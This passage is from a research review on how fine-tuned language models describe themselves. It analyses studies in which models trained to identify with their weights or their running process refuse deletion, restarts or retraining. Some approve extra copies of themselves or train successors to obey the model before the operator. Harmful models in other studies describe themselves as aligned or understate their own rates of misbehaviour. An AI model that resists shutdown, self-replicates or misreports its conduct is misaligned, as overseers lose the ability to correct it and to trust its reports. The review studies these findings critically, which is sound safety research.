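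| What the change would end | Original models | Models trained to call it "I" | Models trained on the other four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

The reported rises are close to the differences between the last two columns, so they seem to compare each model with models trained on the other definitions. Compared with the original models, refusals rose by 18 points for weights, 32 for the process and 43 for the family. Refusals did not change for the goal and fell by 6 points for preferences, which the original models already refused to give up almost every time.

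Comparing trained models with each other is reasonable because it cancels out the general effects of training on 1,200 dialogues about identity. The original Gemma, for example, refused every request to restart its process, but after being trained to identify as that process, it refused only 22% of the time. Gemmas trained on the other definitions refused at most 6% of the time, so training seems to have made Gemma much more willing to accept a restart, and defining "I" as the process only partly offset this. The original models' rates are also unreliable, since the untrained gpt-oss gave a decision about its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts and mostly declined to answer.

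The new definitions therefore did less to make models defend themselves than the reported figures suggest. They more consistently made models more willing to lose things the definition did not cover. In 14 of the 20 such cases, models refused less often than the originals did. Models trained to identify with their model family refused to lose their weights only 5% of the time, and their refusals to lose their preferences fell from 97% to 41%. Someone who believed this definition would have little reason to mind either loss, since the family would continue.

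The models that identified with a running process were an exception. They refused most changes of every kind, including 72% of plans to retire the model family and 85% of plans to replace the goal. They may have treated any change as involving a restart.

In a second test, a team was setting up another copy of the service and could carry over only three things from the current one. Models trained to identify with their weights put the weights first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. Models trained to identify with their model family kept the "archive of earlier checkpoints" only 5% of the time. When Hao and Ho reworded that option to name the model series and its planned successors, the rate rose to 90%, compared with 20% for the originals. The models may have passed over the archive because a family can survive losing it, or they may have picked the option whose wording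 was closest to their training text.

### Copies and successors

Most of these definitions allow more than one "I". The same weights can run on many machines, and many systems can share a goal. Only the running process is unique by definition. Hao and Ho used this to test whether models would follow a definition in situations the training dialogues had not covered. They described another system identical to the model and asked whether it was the same individual. They also asked the model to approve being shut down and having its work given to that system or to an unrelated one, and to approve the creation of an unneeded copy of itself. Finally, they asked it to decide how to train its successor.

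| "I" refers to | Says that the identical system is itself | Approves replacement by the identical system | Approves replacement by an unrelated system | Approves a copy of itself | Trains its successor as its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original models) | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% | 4% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% | 11% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% | 48% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% | 44% |
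| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% | 43% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% | 10% |

The first column of results mostly measures whether the models learned their definitions, because those definitions told them what counts as the same individual. The figure for the family definition is low, at 39%, because many models given that definition answered that both systems belonged to one family, and the researchers did not count that as a yes.

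The next two columns are the best evidence in the experiment that a model can draw consequences from a definition. Both replacement plans delete the model's weights, but the weights-trained models approved 74% of the time when an identical system would keep running and 18% of the time when it would not, as if they had worked out that the weights would still exist elsewhere. Models that identified with their process refused both plans, as their definition implies, because the process ends either way. Lindsey's example of a model primed to say "love" suggests a simpler explanation for the earlier results, that 1,200 dialogues about weights just made weights seem important. But if that were all the training did, the weights-trained models should have objected to both plans.

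Other results go beyond what the definitions imply. A family doesn't end when one member shuts down, so their definition gave family-trained models no reason to object to an unrelated replacement. But their approval was 30 points lower than the original models'. Hao and Ho acknowledge that in this scenario only the definitions based on weights and on the process determine what the model should choose.

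None of the definitions implies that more copies are better, either. But models' average approval for making a copy of themselves rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% after training on the four definitions that allow copies. Part of this is a general willingness to approve copying, since approval for copying an unrelated system also rose, from 0% to between 13% and 29%. Gemma moved the other way. The original model approved a copy of itself 69% of the time, and no trained version did so more than 12% of the time. The other four models had almost never approved before training, and their approval rose more than the average.

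Hao and Ho consider the tendency to self-replicate their most important result for AI safety, because researchers usually expect a model to acquire this tendency in pursuit of some goal, but here it followed from a description of what the model is.

The scenario about successors is less alarming than Hao and Ho make it sound. The model could train its successor to see itself as the model's continuation, to obey the model before the operator, or to obey the operator. They write that about half of the choices by models with a suitable definition of "I" went against the operator's instruction. But the operator only asks for a successor, and the prompt leaves its configuration to the model, so a model that trains the successor to see itself as a continuation hasn't disobeyed anyone. Training the successor to obey the model before the operator is more worrying. The original models never chose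 this, but models that identified with their preferences did 17% of the time.

These choices also may not depend much on the successor being the model's own. In a related scenario, three of the trained models configured an unrelated system's successor and made almost the same choices as they had for their own. They generally let that system keep whatever the definition would count as its self, so they may have learned a view about what any AI is. But every group of trained models approved copies of itself more often than copies of an unrelated system.

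All of these results come from models choosing between written options. No model had access to its own weights or to any tools, so a model that declined an imaginary update might still accept a real one. The researchers also trained each version only once.

### How close the training text is to the test

The training dialogues contain no preferences, but they do define when the model ends. A weights-trained model was trained on the sentence "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere" (a tensor is an array of numbers, here the weights). In the test, it must decide whether to approve deleting every copy of the old weights. To refuse, it only has to recognise that this deletion would be its end as defined in training, and treat that as a reason to refuse.

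The training data doesn't supply the second step, which leads to behaviour. The original models probably had it already, since they refused to have their preferences replaced 97% of the time. Marks and colleagues would expect this of a human-like character. They argue, for example, that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will probably also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. The simplest reading of the experiment is therefore that the models were already reluctant to end, and the training changed what counts as ending. This reading needs both accounts, because the reluctance comes from the characters the model has read about and the new definition determines what it applies to.

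The wording may also have made the second step easier. Hao and Ho filtered out value judgements, but the choice of verb can still imply one, because people rarely say "you end" about things they are happy to lose. They could train another set of models on dialogues that give the same criteria in neutral terms, such as "the word 'I' refers to this file and to nothing else", with no statements about ending. If those models still refused to delete the file, they would have had to infer that deleting it would end them.

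A control for self-reference would be just as useful. Researchers could train a model to say that a different assistant is identical to that assistant's weight file, then ask the model to approve deleting the file. If it refused about as often as it refuses to approve deleting its own weights, it would have learned that deleting such files destroys something, not that it has a personal stake.

### Characters made from known parts

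Of the five definitions, "I am my model family" had the largest effect, compared with the original models, on how often models defended what they had learned to call "I". The models also gave up their weights, process, goal and preferences much more readily, as the definition implies, though most fictional robots would never do so. If fine-tuning could only choose among characters that a model already knows, this definition should have left it with almost nothing to choose, because few characters in books think of themselves as a series of checkpoints. The result is a stronger argument for self-inference than Plunkett and colleagues' example of Macbeth with random preferences about condos, because the fact is about the Assistant and it changed choices that the training data never showed. But Hao and Ho stated the fact outright, so their models did not have to infer it from demonstrations,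 as a model does when it trains on gambles.

Supporters of selection can answer that a new character can be made from existing parts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which post-training shapes the Assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from any one of them, and its values come from those fragments. A king who would give up his life and everything else that is only his to preserve his dynasty has the same priorities as a family-trained model. The model could combine this character with what it knows about checkpoints.

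Some evidence suggests that models store characters in parts and acquire the parts early. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that the vector for "evil" breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each active on matching text from pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors in the model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of its pre-training, and these early vectors still largely worked for steering the finished chat models. Neither result shows that a model has a part for dynastic loyalty, or that family-trained models use one. One could test this by building a vector from stories about royal houses in the original model, before family training, and subtracting it from a family-trained model. If the model then stopped defending its family but could still recite the definition, the loyalty would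 seem to come from those stories.

Much of the self-inference account holds even if this answer is right, as it did in the example of Macbeth's taste in condos. The statements about what the model is would determine which parts the model uses and how those parts fit together.

The two accounts can still make different predictions about which other traits come with the new character. A king who cares about his dynasty usually cares about ancestry, expects obedience from the young and distrusts rival houses. A bare definition implies none of this. The family-trained models were reluctant to give way to a system from another series, which looks a little like distrust of rivals. But models that identified with their preferences were even more reluctant, so this may have nothing to do with families. A better test would be to ask family-trained models about matters far from AI, such as whether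 a daughter should give up her career to take over the family firm. If they had become more likely to say yes than models trained on the other definitions, they would have taken on other traits of the king besides his interest in survival.

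## Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If what a model has learned about itself drives its behaviour, its self-description and behaviour should change together. They did in some of Hao and Ho's tests, but in those tests the researchers wrote the self-description themselves. The results are mixed when the training data contain only examples of harmful behaviour. GPT-4.1 models that became harmful rated themselves as worse, and their ratings improved again after corrective training. But three of six harmful Qwen models consistently said they resembled a well-behaved AI.

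### Self-ratings through misalignment and back

For *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or the 6,000 insecure programs. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the same models on correct answers to the trivia questions or on secure code.

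They took three measurements at each stage. For harmfulness, they collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept the most harmful answer to each. For intentions, they gave the models hypothetical choices, such as whether to tell the truth when it conflicts with the model's own objectives. For self-ratings, they had the models rate themselves on six scales, such as good to evil, in four formats. In one indirect format, they might tell the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then ask an unrelated question and take the language of the answer as the self-rating. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned).

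| Stage | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's answers about itself can help monitor its safety.

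The models' self-ratings match their harmfulness less closely than the correlation suggests. After training on correct trivia, the models were still slightly more harmful than those trained on insecure code, yet they rated themselves as much less misaligned. The smallest trivia-trained model scored 0.60 for harmfulness and 0.14 for self-rated misalignment. Among the models trained on insecure code, GPT-4.1 mini was the most harmful but rated itself as the least misaligned. Training on secure code did not make GPT-4.1 nano less harmful, but its self-rating still improved from 0.35 to 0.23.

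Ratings near the middle of the scale are also hard to interpret, because a model that answered at random would average 0.5. The full-size GPT-4.1 averaged 0.51 after training on insecure code. Models trained on code often replied with irrelevant code, and in two of the four formats the researchers scored ambiguous answers as 0.5. The insecure-code GPT-4.1 also chose the harmful intention only 13% of the time, so its answers about what it was and what it would do did not match. Noise is less likely to explain the results for the trivia models, which averaged 0.67 and chose the harmful intention 90% of the time.

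### Six harmful datasets, two kinds of self-description

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, looked for the same match in an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. They fine-tuned copies of it on six datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, bad legal advice, bad security advice, and insecure code. They then showed each copy 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it more closely resembled in its values, tendencies and typical behaviour.

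The financial, medical and sports models chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of cases. The insecure-code, security and legal models never did, yet they also gave harmful answers. The researchers asked each model 350 provocative questions ten times and kept the worst answer to each question. By this measure, the insecure-code model gave a harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the security model to 97% and the legal model to 92%, compared with 87–93% for the models that chose the misaligned AI. Weckauff and colleagues call a model whose self-description matches its harmful behaviour a "coherent persona", and one whose self-description contradicts it an "inverted persona".

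In another test, each model was shown its own answer to a question next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. The financial, sports and medical models picked their harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but picked their harmless ones no more often than chance. The insecure-code model picked 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its harmful ones. The security and legal models showed the same pattern.

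A model could choose between the two answers in this test without recognising its own writing, because one was always harmful and the other safe. The original Qwen had written a safe alternative to each harmful answer and a harmful alternative to each safe one. A model that always picked the harmful text would seem to recognise all of its harmful answers and none of its safe ones. The results therefore confirm which kind of AI each model describes itself as, but they don't show that any model can recognise its own writing.

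Some of the models that chose the aligned description may also have been right. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten has about a 65% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in ten tries (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), which matches the figure for the insecure-code model. Nine out of ten of its answers would be harmless, so its typical behaviour would resemble that of the aligned AI. By the same calculation, the security model's 97% would correspond to about three harmful answers in ten. Weckauff and colleagues found that every model did better on a single answer than on the worst of ten.

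But this can't easily explain why the legal and medical models describe themselves so differently, since their worst-of-ten figures are similar. A better test would use only questions that a model answers harmfully most of the time. If the legal model still denied that those answers were its own, its self-description would clearly be wrong.

### How sharp the split is

The insecure-code, security and legal models did rate themselves as somewhat misaligned, scoring 0.28–0.41 on the scale from aligned to misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.40 on the same scale. The two studies found similar ratings, but one presents them as self-awareness and the other as part of a failure of self-report.

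The difference comes partly from the question format. A rating can show that a model leans only slightly towards "aligned", but a choice between two descriptions records that slight leaning as "aligned" every time. The researchers also repeated each choice ten times and counted only the majority answer, so a model that chose the aligned description 80% of the time could score close to 100%.

The results for a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, look more like a range:

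| Llama's training data | Chose the misaligned description | Claimed its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% |
| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% |

The datasets are in the same order in both columns, but the second column has no large gap between the two groups. The datasets seem to differ in how much they change the model's self-description, and a forced choice exaggerates the difference.

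Weckauff and colleagues do not know which property of the data is responsible. One possible cause is the data's source. The financial, medical and sports datasets all come from Turner and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, while the other three come from two other projects. The legal and medical datasets may therefore differ in length, tone or how obvious the harm is, as well as in subject. Rewriting the bad legal advice in the style of the bad medical advice would show whether the subject matters.

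### Behaviour and self-description inside the model

Weckauff and colleagues also compared how the models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment. They defined a model's direction for harmful behaviour as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless answers. They found a direction for self-assessment in the same way, using answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned or aligned. In every model, the cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero. The researchers suggest that the models encode behaviour and self-assessment separately, which would allow training to change one without changing the other.

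However, the similarity was also close to zero in the models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so it can't explain why the others differed. Almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero. The two sets of answers were also very different, since many of the self-assessments were a single word or number.

The medical model's direction for harmful behaviour had a similarity of 0.70–0.72 to those of the legal and security models, about as high as its similarity to those of the financial and sports models. Training seems to have produced much the same harmful behaviour in all five models, even though they described themselves in opposite ways.

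The researchers then combined the financial, medical and sports data with the 600 claims of consciousness that Chua and colleagues had written. Models trained on the claims before the harmful data rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful data, but were about equally harmful. If the belief expressed in the rating drove the behaviour, we might expect the models with worse ratings to be more harmful, though they may have had little room to get worse.

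In the reverse order, training on the claims reduced both the harm and the self-rated misalignment. But training on 600 denials of consciousness reduced the harm by a similar amount, so the content of the claims may not matter. Both datasets have the Assistant talk about itself as an AI, which might restore its usual character.

A model's self-description did not carry over to other questions about itself. Before answering a question, each model had to predict how harmful a judge would find its answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that considered itself aligned should have predicted low scores, but all six predicted scores too close to the middle, with no notable difference between those that called themselves aligned and the others.

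### A narrow fact, or an old answer

A simple version of the self-inference account predicts no such split. If the legal model gives harmful answers about women or crime because it has stored "I am misaligned", it should use the same fact when choosing between two descriptions of an AI. A supporter of the account could reply that the model stored something narrower. Bozoukov and colleagues' coding model usually described its code as insecure, and a model could learn "my code is insecure" or "my legal advice is bad" without concluding "I am misaligned".

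This reply explains the self-description but not the behaviour. The provocative questions were about subjects such as stereotypes and discrimination, and a fact about code gives a model no reason to answer them harmfully. The reply also doesn't explain the medical model, because "my medical advice is bad" is just as narrow a fact. The misaligned descriptions also didn't depend on a judgement that the AI was misaligned. In one, the AI calmly says that gender equality is unnecessary and that traditional gender roles are appropriate. A model could recognise its own opinions there without thinking of them as misaligned.

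Another reply is that earlier training had fixed the model's answers about itself, as Kutsyk and Zieliński suggested for models with hidden habits. For each of their models, they trained an adapter that kept the learned behaviour active in the model's activations while it answered general questions about itself. With the adapter, all seven models with a hidden behaviour could report it at least some of the time. This didn't work when they replaced the direction for the behaviour with a random one. But keeping an idea such as French active might make a model mention it whether or not the model knows anything about itself.

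This second reply fits the ratings of 0.28–0.41 well, since they could result from a new tendency competing with a well-practised answer. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. In that study, fine-tuned models were each asked "Who are you?" 100 times. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still gave mostly normal answers, but it gave abnormal ones when told to respond as a Python string. The old answer may survive only in the format the model learned it in.

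One could therefore ask the insecure-code Qwen Weckauff and colleagues' question written as a program. If it chose the misaligned description, its usual choice of the aligned one would look like a leftover from earlier training. This would not show whether the same is true of the legal model, assuming that model was trained on ordinary prose.

If a model can store "I am misaligned" and act on it while consistently saying the opposite, researchers can't use its self-reports to find out whether it has stored this. They would need other evidence. Without it, saying that the model has learned that it is misaligned would mean only that it behaves badly.

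### A character that denies its faults

Persona selection easily explains the financial, medical and sports models because, as Weckauff and colleagues point out, a malicious character would call itself malicious. The other three models could be playing a character that conceals what it is, such as a swindler who insists he is honest.

Some evidence suggests that training on insecure code teaches concealment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used six benchmarks to test a model trained on insecure code and found the largest increase on deception, at 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on its own test of alignment. The paper suggests that the model may treat undisclosed insecure code as more like deception than like general misalignment.

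But the bad medical advice also comes without a warning, and quacks in fiction rarely confess. If concealment in the training data produced a character that denies its faults, the model trained on that advice should have described itself as aligned. The full-size GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code doesn't fit the swindler character either. It scored 0.66 on the scale from good to evil but only 0.33 on the scale from honest to dishonest, and someone hiding bad intentions would be unlikely to admit to being evil.

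Written reasoning could provide a better test, since the misaligned o3-mini models that Miles Wang's team trained sometimes named their persona in it. Someone could train a reasoning model on the bad legal advice, ask it which AI it resembles, and compare its reasoning with its answer. The reasoning should sometimes contradict the answer if the model is playing a character that knowingly lies, but not if it has only kept its old self-description.

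Without such a test, the theory loses much of its content by appealing to a lying character, because it can then explain a confession as the work of an open villain and a denial as the work of a secretive one. Asking what sort of character would give each training answer, as Marks and colleagues do, should have let us predict which dataset would produce which kind of villain. Nobody seems to have made that prediction, and the obvious one for the medical data would have been wrong.

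### Whether there is one character at all

Harmful fine-tuning may not leave the model with a settled character whose self-description could be right or wrong. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 short questions 20 times each, and had another model sort the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. They measured the spread as

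*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group *k*. The number *e*<sup>*H*</sup> is then the effective number of positions, which is 5 if the answers divide equally among five groups. Leading chat models averaged about 1.06. In the fine-tuned models, the number was between 1.1 and 2.3 times as high, and the insecure-code model was among the worst. When Graham and colleagues asked it to say who it was and describe itself, its 20 answers contained five incompatible identities.

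This model gave inconsistent answers when asked how it differed from a standard assistant. One answer was that it could generate malware, and another was that it specialised in romantic stories. Most were vaguer, such as that its purpose was to provide unfiltered information. The model had also become worse at school mathematics problems, so some of the inconsistency may come from general damage to its abilities.

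Graham and colleagues also retested a model trained on the biographical facts that point to Hitler. It was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?" Neither account easily explains this, because a fact about the model should not apply to the user, and a character who thinks he is Hitler should not think the user is Hitler too.

Tagade and colleagues likewise found that most harmful fine-tuning made a model answer "Who are you?" in many different ways, and they describe emergent misalignment as a loss of the Assistant's character rather than the adoption of a new one. Their insecure-code model was an exception and mostly gave normal answers. They checked whether the answers named the right developer and how similar they were, while Graham and colleagues looked for contradictions. This could explain part of the disagreement, because a model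 can correctly say that OpenAI made it and still contradict itself about other things.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a way to distinguish a change in the Assistant's character from a general breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters apart. Researchers would add a term to the harmful fine-tuning that preserves the questionnaire answers the model gives when playing various other characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, training could change its character without causing that breakdown.

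Marks and colleagues also address inconsistency, comparing a model that contradicts itself to an actor who tries to portray a believable person but may fail because the stage directions conflict. On this view, post-training trains the Assistant to call itself helpful, the new data train it to do harm, and the model does both. This explanation is nearly the same as the reply that earlier training had fixed the model's self-description. It also explains the legal model better than a general breakdown does, since a model with no settled character should not describe itself as aligned so consistently.

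### Changing the self-description to change the behaviour

Earlier experiments mostly trained a behaviour and then measured how the model described itself. Tagade and colleagues also tested whether training on self-descriptions changes behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, which made it broadly misaligned, and then asked it questions about itself taken from Chua and colleagues' work on consciousness. An ordinary GPT-4.1 trained on its answers became at least as misaligned as the model that wrote them. Training on the original GPT-4.1's answers to the same questions did not have a similar effect.

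This is what we would expect if a self-description can drive behaviour, but subliminal learning could also explain it. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. A fair control would be to train on the misaligned model's answers about another subject, such as cooking. If those answers transferred the misalignment equally well, the self-descriptions would have no special role.

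Ordinary self-descriptions can also protect a model. GPT-4.1 became less misaligned when Tagade and colleagues mixed them into the data about unpopular tastes than when they mixed in the same share of ordinary instructions and answers. Both mixtures diluted the harmful data equally, which makes this comparison more convincing.

Their methods worked less well for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which had still given mostly normal answers to "Who are you?" Reinforcing a model's usual self-description apparently helps most when the harmful training has disrupted that description. The insecure-code model could become harmful while its self-description stayed largely intact. This is hard to explain if the harm came mainly from a new belief about itself that the model could report.

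## Whether a model's predictions about itself are about itself

When a harmful model calls itself aligned, the description plainly contradicts its behaviour, but a description that matches the behaviour is harder to interpret. A model's report that it seldom lies may be right only because AI assistants in general seldom lie, in which case the report contains nothing specific to that model. Two studies tried to test whether models' self-reports are specific to them, and the results seem to conflict. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that a model could predict its own answers better than another model trained on the same record of them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' descriptions of their usual behaviour fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them.

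### Two models trained on one record

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of replies they had not given. For example, a model might see a list of animals and have to name the second letter of the animal it would add. The researchers chose questions without a correct answer, because different models answer those differently, and did not let the models reason in writing. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

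The researchers then fine-tuned a second model on the record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, did so 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage wasn't simply due to one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

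In another experiment, researchers trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts too. On the prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although it hadn't been trained to predict its new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. It is given the whole prompt, so it can work out internally what it would answer and then pick out the second letter. GPT-4o can't run Llama's network in this way. Singh and colleagues accept that such a model uses information that others lack, but point out that it need not represent anything about its own internal states. It also wouldn't need a stored fact about its habits. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025)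 objects that differences in two models' training data, or in what they learn easily, could alone give each an advantage in predicting itself.

The advantage disappeared on longer replies. For example, models could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive. The advantage also disappeared on at least one real habit, changing an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted whether it would do this 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was correct 76.5% of the time. *Me, Myself, and π* later found that models have some advantage in predicting themselves even without special training, but it also mostly tested replies to a single prompt.

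These results are only indirectly relevant to self-inference. Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge that a model's training data neither contain nor imply, whereas self-inference concerns facts that the data do imply. A model that describes itself as bold after training on gambles might not be introspecting, since anyone who read the gambles could conclude the same. Evans told Filan that nobody really knows whether such a model is introspecting. But comparing a model with an outside predictor is just as useful for testing self-inference.

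### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six companies. They ran the three strongest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without written reasoning, which makes twelve entries. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as discrimination, cheating on an exam, lying under pressure and misusing tools. Each evaluation measured a behaviour under several conditions. For example, the one on giving way to users measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user disagreed, with each exam subject as a separate condition. The model had to predict these rates, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

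The most important control was to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information about itself in particular, its predictions should be more accurate when the question is about itself.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
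| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about "you" did not. With the exact items, the self-question scored 0.03 lower than the general one (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03). The +0.35 for other models' answers is slightly inflated, because averaging several answers removes some of the noise in each. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

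A model might also answer the general question by working out what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this when they asked models to predict the exam results of another model by name. The predictions fitted the predictor's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). They therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person, so that one version used "you" only in the final question and the other didn't use it at all. With the exact items, the two versions scored +0.37 and +0.38. But reading an item may be enough to make a model work out what it would do, however the question is worded. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence than the finding that a model's answers fit other models nearly as well as they fit the model itself.

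A null result also means little if there is nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour that is its own as

1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub>/*c*)²

where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share is only about 4% for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard. It is about 97% for a test in which the model plays an airline's agent and a customer presses it to break company policy.

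The self-question did better than the general one on that test (+0.11 against −0.09) and on a related measure of how often the agent passes the customer to a human (+0.22 against +0.02). But each result rests on at most seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves did better on the first (+0.24) and about as well on the second (+0.21). The average over all nine evaluations also includes one on misuse under pressure, where the self-question did much worse than the general one (+0.06 against +0.43) because models asked about themselves tended to deny that they would ever do it.

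### Flattering answers at every scale

Models answered differently when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. They predicted exam accuracy 7 points higher for themselves when given only a description, so they weren't just lowering every number. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but they had predicted in advance that models would understate their rates.

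The wording of the question seems to invite answers of zero when models are asked about themselves. When the researchers changed only the subject of the final question, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about a typical assistant. They suggest that models answer "would you" with a statement of policy ("I would not"), but answer the general question with an estimate of how often something happens. Harmful models that call themselves aligned may also be stating a policy.

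The strongest models were not measurably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their bare self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, but the interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest advantage. With the exact items, the strongest models scored +0.36 and the smaller models +0.32, and removing "you" from the question did not lower the strongest models' scores. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give more accurate bare self-reports (a correlation of +0.48), and a larger sample might confirm this trend.

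### Training on a moving target

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers to questionnaires. Each training example showed several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes", with the model's measured rate as the correct answer. They then tested the models on new topics, using a measure of how much more readily a model endorses a trait when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". This tendency differs a lot between models.

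The fine-tuning also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. The table gives correlations, except for the last column, which gives the average change in the measured quantity.

| Model | Predictions and behaviour before training | Predictions and behaviour after training | New predictions and old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
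| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes the model it used to be, citing Llama as the main example. But if they labelled their columns correctly, only Qwen clearly fits this description. Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it was trained to report, much as GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed answers in the 2024 experiment.

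*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained to explain their own behaviour. The behaviour drifted at every adapter rank tested, from 32 to 256, but the explanations fit the new behaviour better than they fit the original behaviour only at the higher ranks or with full fine-tuning. Less drift at low rank could not by itself explain the difference.

Training models on accurate descriptions of themselves changed their behaviour, most likely because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the descriptions. This drift is hard to reconcile with a simple version of self-inference, in which models act on what they learn about themselves. If that were how it worked, training on an accurate description should not change their behaviour.

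Self-reports can also improve because training makes a model more typical, as happened with Gemma. After the questionnaire training, Gemma's bare self-reports on the discrimination test improved by 0.41, but the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma better than before, by 0.12. At most 0.29 of the improvement was therefore specific to Gemma.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the 2024 style of training, using 30,000 questions about single replies. Llama's accuracy on these rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its bare self-reports on the behavioural evaluations hardly changed (from +0.18 to +0.19). This result largely resolves the apparent conflict between the two studies. A model can work out its reply to a prompt while reading it, but reading a single prompt doesn't make it compute how often it gives way to users in general. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach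 a model such a rate only as a memorised fact, though they haven't looked inside a model to check.

### Which fine-tuning experiments have a general baseline

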